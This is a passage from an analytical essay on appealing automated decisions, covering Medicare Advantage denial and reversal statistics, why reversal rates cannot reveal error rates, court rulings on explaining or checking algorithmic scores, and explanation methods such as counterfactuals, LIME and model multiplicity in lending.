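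Requiring proof before use can also keep a worse process in place. If the disability office where two judges had rates of 89 and 19 percent had to reject any software until someone proved it accurate, claimants' outcomes would still depend on which judge they got. It would be fairer to test both the new system and the process it would replace, and compare the results.

Proof that a system works matters most when people cannot see the decision or cannot recognise a mistake. This is the case for software that selects patients for a care programme or filters job applications, and for most risk predictions. Proof is also essential when wrongly approving one person would endanger another, as with driving licences.

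A city can rely more on appeals for simple factual decisions such as camera fines, and could reasonably begin there with modest testing. Disputes about a system's purpose need to go to a body with authority over the rule itself.

Decisions about benefits and medical cover usually need both audits and appeals. The stakes are high, faults in the method can affect thousands of people, and an audit may not sample a file that contains a mistake. The agency or insurer could also use audits and appeals to check each other, by tracking the outcomes of appeals against decisions that its auditors have passed. If reviewers keep overturning those decisions, either the auditors or the reviewers are applying the wrong standard, and someone outside the organisation should find out which.

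## Who appeals, and what reversal rates show

Appeals can substitute for testing only if the people who receive wrong decisions appeal them. Checking this requires a count of appeals and an independent review of the decisions nobody appealed. Few organisations have both, but private Medicare plans in the United States do.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member and the insurer pays for care. An insurer can therefore gain by refusing to cover treatment. For many expensive treatments, it requires prior authorisation, meaning the doctor must get the insurer's approval first.

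Insurers' clinical staff review requests, and some insurers and contractors use algorithms to assess what care a patient needs. The published records show how often people appeal and how those appeals turn out. They don't separate the staff's role in a decision from the algorithm's, so they can't show how often any particular algorithm is wrong.

### What insurers report about appeals

The health policy research group KFF compiles the figures that Medicare Advantage insurers send to the government. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

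Together these figures mean that insurers undid about 9 percent of their denials, or roughly 380,000. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million.

Reversal rates were already high in 2014 to 2016. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, found a rate of 75 percent for those years, counting both refusals to authorise treatment and refusals to pay for treatment already given.

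Appeal and reversal rates vary widely among insurers. Patients and doctors appealed 19.9 percent of denials at CVS Health in 2024, but only 1.6 percent at Kaiser. Centene reversed 95.5 percent of the denials people appealed, and Kaiser reversed 51 percent. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle disagreements before the plan issues a denial. They may also be less willing to challenge the plan's denials. The rates are consistent with either explanation.

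A new federal rule made insurers in several markets publish figures for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives these reversal rates:

- 67 percent in Medicare Advantage
- 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes
- 43 percent in the federal marketplace, where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act

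The 2025 Medicare figure is well below the 80.7 percent for 2024, but insurers may not have changed their behaviour. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, and KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members, not its number of appeals. Insurers also did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reports reversing 0 percent could have rejected a thousand appeals or received none.

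### A random sample of denials

HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes a check that did not depend on anyone appealing. The inspector general collected every denial issued between 1 and 7 June 2019 by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which covered nearly 80 percent of the programme's members. The office then drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials, stratified by the number of denials each insurer issued. Three were ineligible, which left 247.

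Medical billing experts compared each denial with Medicare's coverage rules. If the case depended on medical need, a physician read the patient's records, and the treatment counted as necessary only if a panel of three physicians agreed.

The office estimated that 13.3 percent of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's rules (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent). One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. The insurer's own criteria treated canes and walkers as similar and allowed one every five years. Medicare's rules had no such limit, and the patient could not walk safely with a cane.

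Insurers could dispute some of the denials in the 13 percent. The agency that runs Medicare let them add clinical criteria that did not contradict its own rules, and its guidance was too vague for the inspector general to determine whether all of these denials were improper. The reviewers also relied on records the insurers gave them.

Appeal records for the same year, 2019, show that patients and doctors appealed about 7.5 percent of denials and insurers reversed roughly 80 percent of those, so appeals undid about 6 percent of all denials. The random sample suggests that about 13 percent of denials were wrong. At that central estimate, more than half of the errors stood even if every reversal corrected a real error. If the true error rate was 8.9 percent, about a third stood, and if it was 19.3 percent, more than two-thirds did.

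The two sources also cover different denials. KFF's figures cover all insurers over a year and include partial denials. The sample covers large insurers in one week and leaves out extras that traditional Medicare does not provide, such as gym memberships.

The inspector general's follow-up avoids this problem because it tracked the same denials. Projecting from the sample, the HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that 1,631 of the 12,273 requests denied that week met the rules. It estimated that insurers reversed 343 of those 1,631 denials within three months, leaving about four in five in place. Patients had 60 days to appeal and insurers normally had 30 days to answer, so most first appeals should have been over by then. The reversal estimate rests on a small number of cases, and these reversals could have made up from 1.4 to 5.7 percent of all the week's denials.

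Insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that somebody appealed. The other wrong denials stood because nobody appealed them.

### Care after a hospital stay

Averages across all treatments hide large differences. In June 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General published two studies of patients who are ready to leave hospital but still need care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers two costlier options. Long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions, often for weeks, and rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for example after a stroke.

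Both studies looked at decisions by 19 insurers in June 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings the main results together. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
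| Rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The reversal rate for skilled nursing is more than twice the rate for either of the other two kinds of care, and it got most of the attention. But appeals overturned a similar share of denials for all three. Out of every 100 requests, insurers denied and then approved about eight for long-term hospitals, seven for rehabilitation and two for skilled nursing. Ranking the three by reversal rate would suggest that nursing decisions were the worst, although insurers reversed a larger share of their decisions about the other two.

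Patients who win an appeal still lose time. KFF puts the average delay at five to six days. For skilled nursing, Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that 17 percent of people who appealed waited ten days or more. Most wait in a hospital bed, where extra days raise the risk of infections and falls, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026).

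The skilled nursing study also reported on naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group that works for several insurers. It handled half of the nursing requests and denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. When people appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97 percent. NaviHealth also denied requests for more expensive care more often than others did. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* gives naviHealth's denial rates as 73 percent for long-term hospitals and 68 percent for rehabilitation.

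LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, says in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that naviHealth uses an algorithm to decide on authorisations and the length of nursing stays. The 97 percent is the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed, but LeadingAge treats it as how often such tools get decisions wrong. Suppose naviHealth receives 1,000 nursing requests and denies 140, and people appeal its denials at the average rate of 18 percent. Insurers then receive about 25 appeals and reverse 24 of the denials. Nobody has reviewed the other 115, so the number of wrong denials could be 24, or it could be close to 140. Either number is far below 97 percent of naviHealth's 1,000 decisions. The figures also don't show how many of these denials came from the algorithm and how many from a person who disagreed with it.

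### Why insurers reverse so many denials

The obvious explanation for a 95 percent reversal rate is that the first decisions were bad. The inspector general took it as a sign that insurers had initially denied some patients care they needed, and other results in the study are consistent with this interpretation. Denial rates for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4 percent at one insurer to 23 percent at another, a gap that would be hard to explain by differences between their patients. According to LeadingAge, for-profit plans denied 13 percent of requests and nonprofit plans 8 percent.

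Insurers denied 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent for other patients. Some insurers said the residents could go back to their nursing home and have occasional nursing visits there, or were too impaired to take part in daily therapy.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied that doctors' offices often supply information on appeal that was missing from the original request, as Becker's reported in *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. In such cases, both the denial and the reversal might have been reasonable, because the insurer had more information on appeal.

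The 2019 figures give AHIP's position some support. Appeals overturned about 6 percent of all denials that year, but the inspector general estimated that only 2.8 percent of denials were both wrong and later reversed. The other reversals may have involved requests that did not meet the rules when the insurer first reviewed them. However, the margin of error on the 2.8 percent estimate extends to almost 6 percent, so the two rates may not differ.

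An insurer can also be wrong that paperwork is missing. In one case from the 2019 sample, an insurer denied a CT scan to a patient with endometrial cancer, then approved it five weeks later, after the provider sent more information and appealed. The inspector general's physicians found that the original request had contained enough to justify the scan.

A third possibility is that insurers concede appeals to avoid outside review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent organisation. If that organisation disagrees, its decision lowers the plan's star rating, the quality score Medicare publishes. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might find it cheaper to concede them all. This could explain why the 2025 reversal rate was higher in Medicare Advantage than in the other two markets, where upheld denials do not go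 to outside medical review automatically. The inspector general has offered an explanation more favourable to insurers, that the prospect of outside review makes them check their denials more carefully.

Outside review can't fully explain this, because it applies equally to long-term hospitals and rehabilitation, where insurers upheld most of the denials people appealed. KFF also found that UnitedHealth reversed 81 percent of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care without any automatic review. Cost may matter too. In 2023, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay and $43,000 for a long-term hospital stay, so an insurer loses less by conceding a skilled nursing stay.

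UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed nursing denials. Either nearly all of those denials were wrong, or its reviewers had largely stopped separating good appeals from bad ones, as Schwartz thought judges would in Shavell's model.

The counts alone cannot show which of the three explanations is right, because all of them produce the same high number. Finding out requires reading the files, which the inspector general plans to do for a sample of requests for post-hospital care, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*. The results may not describe current practice exactly, because the industry has been changing its rules. In response to the 2026 studies, the insurers' advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance (2026) said that plans had since dropped more than 15 percent of prior authorisations in Medicare Advantage.

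### Two systems with the same reversal rate

Researchers who study courts have faced a version of this problem for decades. In the model from *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984), the two sides settle unless they disagree enough about who would win at trial.

Suppose a plaintiff thinks a case is exactly on the legal line and puts the chance of winning at 50 percent, while the defendant thinks the facts are somewhat weaker and puts it at 16 percent. With estimates that far apart, they may well go to court. If the case is plainly weak, the same difference in how they read the facts might only separate an estimate of 2 percent from one of almost zero, so they have little reason to litigate. Trial records therefore consist mainly of close cases.

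Priest and Klein also predicted that under certain conditions plaintiffs would tend to win about half of all trials, regardless of the legal standard, and that nothing about the law could be inferred from the win rate. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, find only modest support for the first prediction and think the second is false. Theory and data still support the more basic claim that the cases people take to trial are not a random sample of their disputes.

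Unlike a party to a lawsuit, a patient who is denied a scan usually has nothing to bargain with and simply decides whether to appeal, so there is no reason to expect insurers to reverse half of their denials. But people who appeal, like people who go to trial, are not a random sample.

Two hypothetical automated systems each refuse 1,000 people. The first wrongly refuses 50 of them, and the second wrongly refuses 300. In each system, 40 of the people wrongly refused appeal, and so do 10 of those correctly refused. The reviewers make no mistakes.

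| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong refusals appealed | 40 | 40 |
| Right refusals appealed | 10 | 10 |
| Appeal rate | 5% | 5% |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 10 | 260 |

The appeal records alone make the two systems look equally good, although the second makes six times as many wrong refusals and leaves 26 times as many uncorrected.

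A little algebra shows what is missing. Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and *c* the share of correctly refused people who appeal. If the reviewers are always right, then

appeal rate = *ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*

reversal rate = *ew* / (appeal rate)

The records contain two numbers, but there are three unknowns. In the first system *w* is 80 percent, and in the second it is 13 percent. The second system might send vaguer letters or refuse people who are too ill to argue. With an appeal rate of 5 percent and a reversal rate of 80 percent, anywhere from 40 to 990 of every 1,000 refusals could be wrong.

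A random sample of denials provides an estimate of *e*, the missing number. For Medicare Advantage in 2019, *e* was 13.3 percent in the sample and *ew* was about 6 percent, so *w* would be about 45 percent if every reversal corrected a real error. The inspector general's follow-up of the same denials suggests that *w* was nearer 21 percent.

Reversal rates still have some use without a sample. If the reviewers are competent, the system made at least as many errors as there were reversals. Klerman and Lee also argue that win rates can support conclusions about the law if researchers model how cases reach trial. A sudden rise in one insurer's reversal rate for one treatment would be worth investigating if the same kinds of patients were appealing as before. A rate of 95 percent is a good reason to examine the files. But neither an organisation nor its critics can use a reversal rate to show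 how accurate the system is.

### People who do not appeal

Some people don't appeal because they think the denial was right or because they can accept an alternative the insurer offered. These reasons probably account for many of the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed in 2024. They are a poor explanation for not appealing the wrong denials in the 2019 sample, where a doctor had requested care that met Medicare's rules and the patient would very likely have won.

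There is little direct evidence about these people. The Medicare Rights Center runs a national helpline, and nearly a third of its calls last year were about denials. It often hears from people who are confused by their insurer's letters, do not know how to begin an appeal, cannot wait for the result, or face several denials at once. These callers knew they had a problem and found someone to ask, so the helpline presumably misses the people who had the most trouble.

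A patient can also respond to a denial by going without the treatment or paying for it. Someone who can afford a $112 walker may reasonably buy it instead of appealing. An appeal matters much more to a patient who cannot afford the walker, but that patient faces the same obstacles.

In the 2026 studies, people appealed more often when the denied care was more expensive. They appealed 18 percent of denials for skilled nursing, 31 percent for rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term hospitals. That fits Shavell's assumption that people weigh what they could win against the trouble of appealing. The pattern is still somewhat surprising, because patients who need a long-term hospital are among the sickest and least able to fill in forms. Their families or the hospital probably appeal for them. A hospital that wants to discharge a patient has its own reasons to get a denial reversed.

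The inspector general's 2019 audit included a second random sample, of refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. In these cases the doctor or hospital is owed money and can dispute the refusal. The office estimated that 18.1 percent of these refusals were wrong, and that insurers had reversed about 35 percent of the wrong ones within three months, compared with 21 percent of wrong refusals for treatment that patients were still waiting for. The margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be chance, but a higher rate for payment refusals is what one would expect if billing departments appeal more readily than patients do.

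Ordinary Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for only a few services. KFF reports that in 2022 people appealed 19.6 percent of its denials for non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3 percent of those appeals. For medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs and artificial legs, they appealed 1.5 percent of denials and won 63.9 percent of those appeals. An ambulance company that carries the same patient several times a week has a lot of income at stake and may appeal even weak cases. When hardly anyone appeals, those who do may have unusually strong cases, and many others with good cases may have given up. But a low appeal rate doesn't always come with a high reversal rate, as Kaiser's figures show.

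An organisation that wanted to know whether its appeal route reached the people it had wronged would need to contact some of those who never used it. It could take a random sample of unappealed refusals, find the wrong ones, and ask the people affected why they had not appealed. Someone who did not understand the letter needs a clearer one, while someone who was too ill to appeal needs another person to do it for them or a review that starts automatically.

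### Appeals written with AI

Chatbots can now draft an appeal letter in minutes, and since 2024 services such as Fight Health Insurance and Claimable have offered to do it for American patients. If people don't appeal because writing the letter takes too much effort, the appeal rate should rise.

There is little sign so far in the federal figures that chatbots have increased appeals. People appealed 7.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019 and about 11 percent in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The rate was 11.7 percent in 2023 and 11.5 percent in 2024. Most of the increase happened before patients had these tools, and the rate was flat in the second full year after they appeared. Few patients may have been using them for appeals by then. The figures insurers published for 2025 would be more informative if they included the number of appeals. Insurers also don't report which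 letters a chatbot helped write.

If most customers of a company that sells AI-written appeals win, that doesn't show that the tool helps. Insurers reversed about four in five appealed denials in 2024, so most people who wrote their own letters won too. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of people with new denials, then compare how many in each half appealed and how many got the care they had been denied.

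The effect on patients may be modest. A chatbot can turn a denial letter and medical records into an argument, but it cannot help someone who has thrown the letter away or supply a test result that only the doctor has. The effect could be larger if doctors' offices used such tools, because the offices already file many of the appeals and could then appeal every denial.

Easier appeals would also change what the reversal rate means. In the second imaginary system, suppose that AI-written letters lead 200 more people who were wrongly refused to appeal, along with 300 more who were rightly refused. Reviewers now hear 550 appeals and reverse 240 refusals. The reversal rate falls from 80 to 44 percent, while the number of wrong refusals corrected rises from 40 to 240. The organisation could present the lower rate as evidence that its first decisions had improved, although they had not changed.

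If everyone appealed, the reversal rate would equal the error rate, 5 percent for the first system and 30 percent for the second. But reviewers would have to decide 1,000 cases instead of 50, with the same care. An organisation that had automated its refusals to save money might be tempted to automate the review too.

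## What a person must know to show that a decision is wrong

Anyone who appeals a decision has to say what is wrong with it, even if a chatbot writes the appeal. The organisation that made the decision holds most of the information they need to do this. Two courts have considered how much of it the person should get. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) focused on what the organisation must explain, while a federal court in Texas focused on what the person must be able to check.

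### A phone contract in Austria

An Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her a poor credit risk. When CK asked for the reasons, the bureau said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her even indicated that her credit was very good.

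An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the bureau had not told CK enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had complied, although the bureau had sent her nothing new. CK sued again, and the court asked an expert what the bureau should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the bureau's answers were true.

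The Austrian court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the bureau must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used and how. According to the press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let her both understand and challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. She can also get a copy of her data under another part of the same article and check whether they are correct.

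The bureau had refused to say more because its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally let companies withhold such information. The Court ruled that a country cannot have such a blanket rule. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see.

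CK can therefore check her own data, but to find out whether the bureau's account of its method is true, she may have to rely on an official who has seen more than she has.

### Teachers' scores in Houston

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district in Texas rated many of its teachers with software from the company SAS. The software compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A score below −2 earned the lowest rating. If a teacher's students fell 3.02 points short and the standard error was 1.5, the teacher would score −2.01. A shortfall of 2.98 points would give −1.99 and a better rating.

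The process was only partly automated, since test results at first counted for half of a teacher's appraisal and officials decided whom to dismiss. But the district treated low scores as proof of ineffective teaching and aimed to remove at least 85 percent of the teachers who had them.

SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. The district admitted that mistakes could occur, but said it could not recalculate one teacher's score alone. It would have to pay to run the analysis again for the whole district, and this might change everyone else's score. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind every other teacher's score to be sure that her own was right.

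The teachers' union and nine teachers sued, and the district asked the court to reject their claims without a trial. In the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the judge let one claim proceed, which was that the district had denied the teachers due process because they had no meaningful way to check that it had calculated their scores correctly. The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a drug test. The laboratory no longer had their urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeal court overturned the dismissals.

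The judge thought that SAS could keep its code secret, but that a public agency had to stop using a secret algorithm for such decisions if it could not give people due process while using it. The case never went to trial. According to the AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge.

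This protects people better than the European ruling in one respect, because an organisation must stop using a score that it cannot let them check. But it covers only government bodies, and only when something like a teacher's job is at stake, so a customer of a private lender could not rely on it.

It also covers only one kind of mistake. The judge used "accurate" to mean that SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the method measured good teaching. They had argued that the scores were biased against some kinds of classes and varied with the model or test used. Education Week (2017) reported that teachers of high-achieving students and of children learning English were at risk of lower scores. The judge replied to the teachers that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as they have some rational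 connection to the goal.

### Two senses in which a refusal can be wrong

The Houston judge distinguished a wrong calculation from a poor method. Freiesleben and colleagues draw finer distinctions between possible errors, with definitions that apply to any yes-or-no decision. They judge a decision by the decider's own aims, such as a bank's aim of lending to people who will repay, and leave aside whether those aims are fair.

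Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent. Nadia, an imaginary applicant, earns €30,000 and has debts of €12,000 on file. The lender's model puts her chance at 76 percent, so it refuses her. To say whether this is wrong, we have to compare three decisions, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

- *N* = 1 if Nadia would in fact repay, and 0 if she would not.
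- *E* = 1 if *p*(*x*) > *t*, and 0 otherwise. Here *x* is the truth about the features the lender considers, such as her income and debts, *p*(*x*) is the real probability that someone with those features repays, and *t* is the lender's threshold.
- *A* = 1 if *m*(*x′*) > *t*, and 0 otherwise. Here *x′* is what the lender has on file, and *m* is the model's estimate. This is the decision Nadia actually received.

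Her refusal is normatively contestable if she would have repaid (*A* ≠ *N*). It is epistemically contestable if the true facts put her above the lender's threshold (*A* ≠ *E*).

A refusal can be wrong in one sense and right in the other. Suppose 100 applicants each have a real 76 percent chance of repaying, the lender's threshold rules out all of them, and 76 would have repaid. Those 76 refusals are normatively contestable, but none is epistemically contestable. Nobody can tell in advance which 76 applicants would repay, so an applicant usually has to argue about *E*.

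Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels, which concern cases close to the applicant's own.

| Level | What it means for a refused applicant | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | She would have repaid | Overlooked facts |
| Epistemically contestable | The true facts put her above the threshold | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly for some set of facts close to hers | Counterfactuals, Anchors |
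| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is off for some set of facts close to hers | LIME |

If the lender's data are correct, any error the model makes about the applicant is also an error among cases similar to hers. However, an error in another similar case does not show that the model is wrong about her. Nearly every model makes some mistakes, so finding one there gives the lender little reason to change the decision about her.

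### What explanation methods reveal

*The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) describes three reasons why people cannot see how a system works. A company may keep the workings secret, as SAS did. They may make sense only to specialists, like the formula that CK's expert wanted. Or they may be too complex for anyone to follow. Computer scientists have developed methods that avoid all three obstacles by changing the inputs and recording what happens to the output, without looking inside the model. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three of these methods and ask what each would prove when combined with common sense about how lending should work.

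A counterfactual explanation may show that a trivial difference in the facts would have changed the decision. This usually means something is wrong, because people in nearly the same position should get the same answer, with exceptions such as two applicants aged 17 and 18. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German credit records and found an applicant who was refused a loan of 1,344 but would have been approved for 1,382. It makes no sense to refuse someone a loan but approve a slightly bigger one, so at least one decision must be wrong. However, the mistake could be the approval, in which case the refusal should stand.

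Freiesleben and colleagues designed this example to look bad. They let the model fit its training data too closely, then searched all the refused applicants for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. The model was right 68 percent of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70 percent. The example shows what a counterfactual can reveal, but not how often real lenders' models behave like this.

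LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, shows which facts push the estimate up or down. It creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For the same German applicant, LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight, so asking for more money improved the model's estimate. If larger loans are riskier, and the weighted sum fits the model closely enough, the model's estimates must be wrong for this applicant or similar ones.

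But wrong estimates can still lead to the right decisions. Suppose that among people like the applicant, the real chance of repaying rises with income from 51 to 69 percent, while the model's estimate falls from 98 to 62 percent. LIME would correctly show that the model lowers its estimate as income rises, when it should raise it. But with an approval threshold of 50 percent, the model would still be right to approve all of these people, because their real chances of repaying are all above the threshold.

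The Anchors method finds a short rule that nearly guarantees the decision for people like the applicant. In the German data, one such rule combined certain categories of current account with a loan of more than 31.5 months, and the model refused everyone who met it. An applicant might object that people with good savings should get long loans. Ten people in the training data met both the model's refusal rule and an approval rule of this kind. If the approval rule is right, the model was wrong about those ten, but the applicant may not be one of them. If she has the savings and they are enough to justify a loan, she has a good case, but she can make it without the Anchor, using only the approval rule and her refusal letter.

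Nadia learns even less from her explanation. Suppose that in the lender's model each extra €1,000 of income adds one percentage point to her chance of repaying, and each extra €1,000 of debt subtracts two. With €4,000 more income she would reach exactly 80 percent, which is not above the threshold, and with €5,000 more she would reach 81. The lender tells her that it would have approved her if her income were €5,000 higher. This is true and sounds reasonable, but the lender calculates it from the file, so it would be just as true if the €12,000 of debt on file were a mistake, and Nadia could get the same explanation whether the refusal was right or wrong.

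### Wrong data and overlooked facts

Suppose that €3,000 of the debt on Nadia's file is a car loan she has already paid off. Her real debts are €9,000, and with that figure the model estimates her chance of repaying at 82 percent. The refusal is epistemically contestable, provided that the model is sound. The lender can hardly deny that the model is sound without casting doubt on all its other decisions.

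Some mistakes in a file don't change the outcome. If the error were only €1,000, Nadia would reach 78 percent and the refusal would stand. So she needs to see the data the lender used, prove that they are wrong, and find out what the model would have done with the correct data. Freiesleben and colleagues think people should be able to find this out by running the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

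A decision can also be wrong because the file, though accurate, leaves something out. Suppose Nadia really does owe €12,000, and that 76 percent of people with her income and debts repay. She has also paid her rent on time for five years, which the model does not consider. Of 1,000 such people, 400 have a rent record like hers, and 352 of them (88 percent) repay. Of the other 600, only 408 (68 percent) repay. Refusing Nadia is therefore wrong once her rent record is included, even though it is correct on the lender's own data.

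Freiesleben and colleagues call facts like this overruling evidence. This evidence is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision is normatively wrong, especially when the question is about the past. If software accuses a student of cheating, for example, the drafts and version history of her essay may show that she wrote it. Nadia's case is about the future, and her rent record only makes it more likely that she will repay.

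Freiesleben and colleagues also claim to prove that taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This holds for a threshold of 50 percent, but it can fail for Nadia's lender, which uses a threshold of 80 percent. Suppose the lender approves 200 people whose chance of repaying is 85 percent, and 30 of them default. It then learns that half of them have a 95 percent chance and half a 75 percent chance, so it refuses the second half. Now 5 people default and the lender turns away 75 people who would have repaid, which makes 80 mistakes instead of 30. The lender still loses less, because its threshold implies that one bad loan costs it as much as turning away four good borrowers.

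In practice, the lender probably has no data on how rent payments relate to loan repayments, so it cannot calculate the 88 percent, and Nadia has to persuade someone that her record matters enough. Applicants will also send in only the facts that help them, so a reviewer who raises an applicant's chances for every good reference will approve too many loans.

### When equally good models disagree

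The third kind of evidence comes from other models that the lender could have used. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. A lender could repeat the process 100 times and get 100 models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about some applicants. Suppose 70 of them would refuse Nadia and 30 would approve her. If she should get the loan, 70 are wrong about her, and if she should not, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her. In general, if her data are correct,

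chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

The right-hand side cannot exceed one half. Freiesleben and colleagues think the lender should report this figure to her. They also think that disagreement can justify reversing the decision unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the model it used.

The figure doesn't show whether most of the models would approve or refuse Nadia. It is 30 percent when 70 models would refuse her, and also when 70 would approve her and the lender happened to use one of the other 30. In the first case, the 30 models that would approve her are a reason to look at her file again, but not to overturn the decision, because most of the models would also refuse her. In the second case she has a strong argument, because the lender's choice of model was arbitrary and most equally good models would have approved her.

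It also matters why the models disagree. If their estimates for Nadia all fall between 78 and 82 percent, they disagree only because she is close to the lender's threshold, as some applicants will be wherever it is set. Reversing every such refusal would in effect lower the threshold. But if the estimates range from 40 to 95 percent, the lender can learn very little about her from the models and should look for better evidence before refusing.

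Agreement among the 100 models does not prove that a decision is right, either. They all learned from the same data, so if the data underrate people like Nadia, they may all refuse her for the same bad reason.

Disagreement among the models should therefore be enough to get a decision reviewed, and to reverse a refusal that most of the models would not have made. Nadia could not find out herself whether the models disagree, though. The lender would have to train the extra models, and it would have some reason to choose ones that agree. Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to draw the models at random, without reference to the applicant's data.

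They also argue that people in the EU may already have a right to all three kinds of evidence. The GDPR lets people see their data and express their point of view, which should include sending in facts the lender left out. A right to learn about disagreement between models is harder to find in the GDPR. The CJEU's judgment requires a company to explain the procedure it actually applied, and the lender did not apply the other 99 models to anyone.

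### Letting people query the model

Counterfactuals are more useful when the applicant can choose them. Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside, but Huang and Grote treat it as one of three common ways a decision goes wrong, along with errors in the data and patterns that do not fit the person. They ask whether a counterfactual would help in each case.

Employers turned down Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs after he took a personality test. To show discrimination, he would have needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. A PhD would also have got him one, but knowing that would not have helped him. He also had to connect the low score to his illness and show that the illness did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to help with that, but another applicant with the same score might not.

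A pattern may also hold for most people but not for the applicant. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whose hospital's software predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue but would not have done so if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see this.

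A counterfactual helps with a mistake in the data, like the wrong debt ratio in Aisha's file, only if it happens to include the wrong figure.

A decision usually has many true counterfactuals, and an organisation that wants to avoid an argument can choose one that is unlikely to prompt a challenge. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own questions to the model, up to a limit. Nadia could ask what would have happened if her debts had been €9,000, and Behm could ask about his test score. People know things about their own lives that the organisation does not, so they may think of questions it would never have asked.

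The limit is there mainly for privacy. With enough answers, someone could reconstruct the model or work out sensitive information about other people. Huang and Grote acknowledge other costs too:

- People who understand the model could game it, and those who are already well off would probably do this best.
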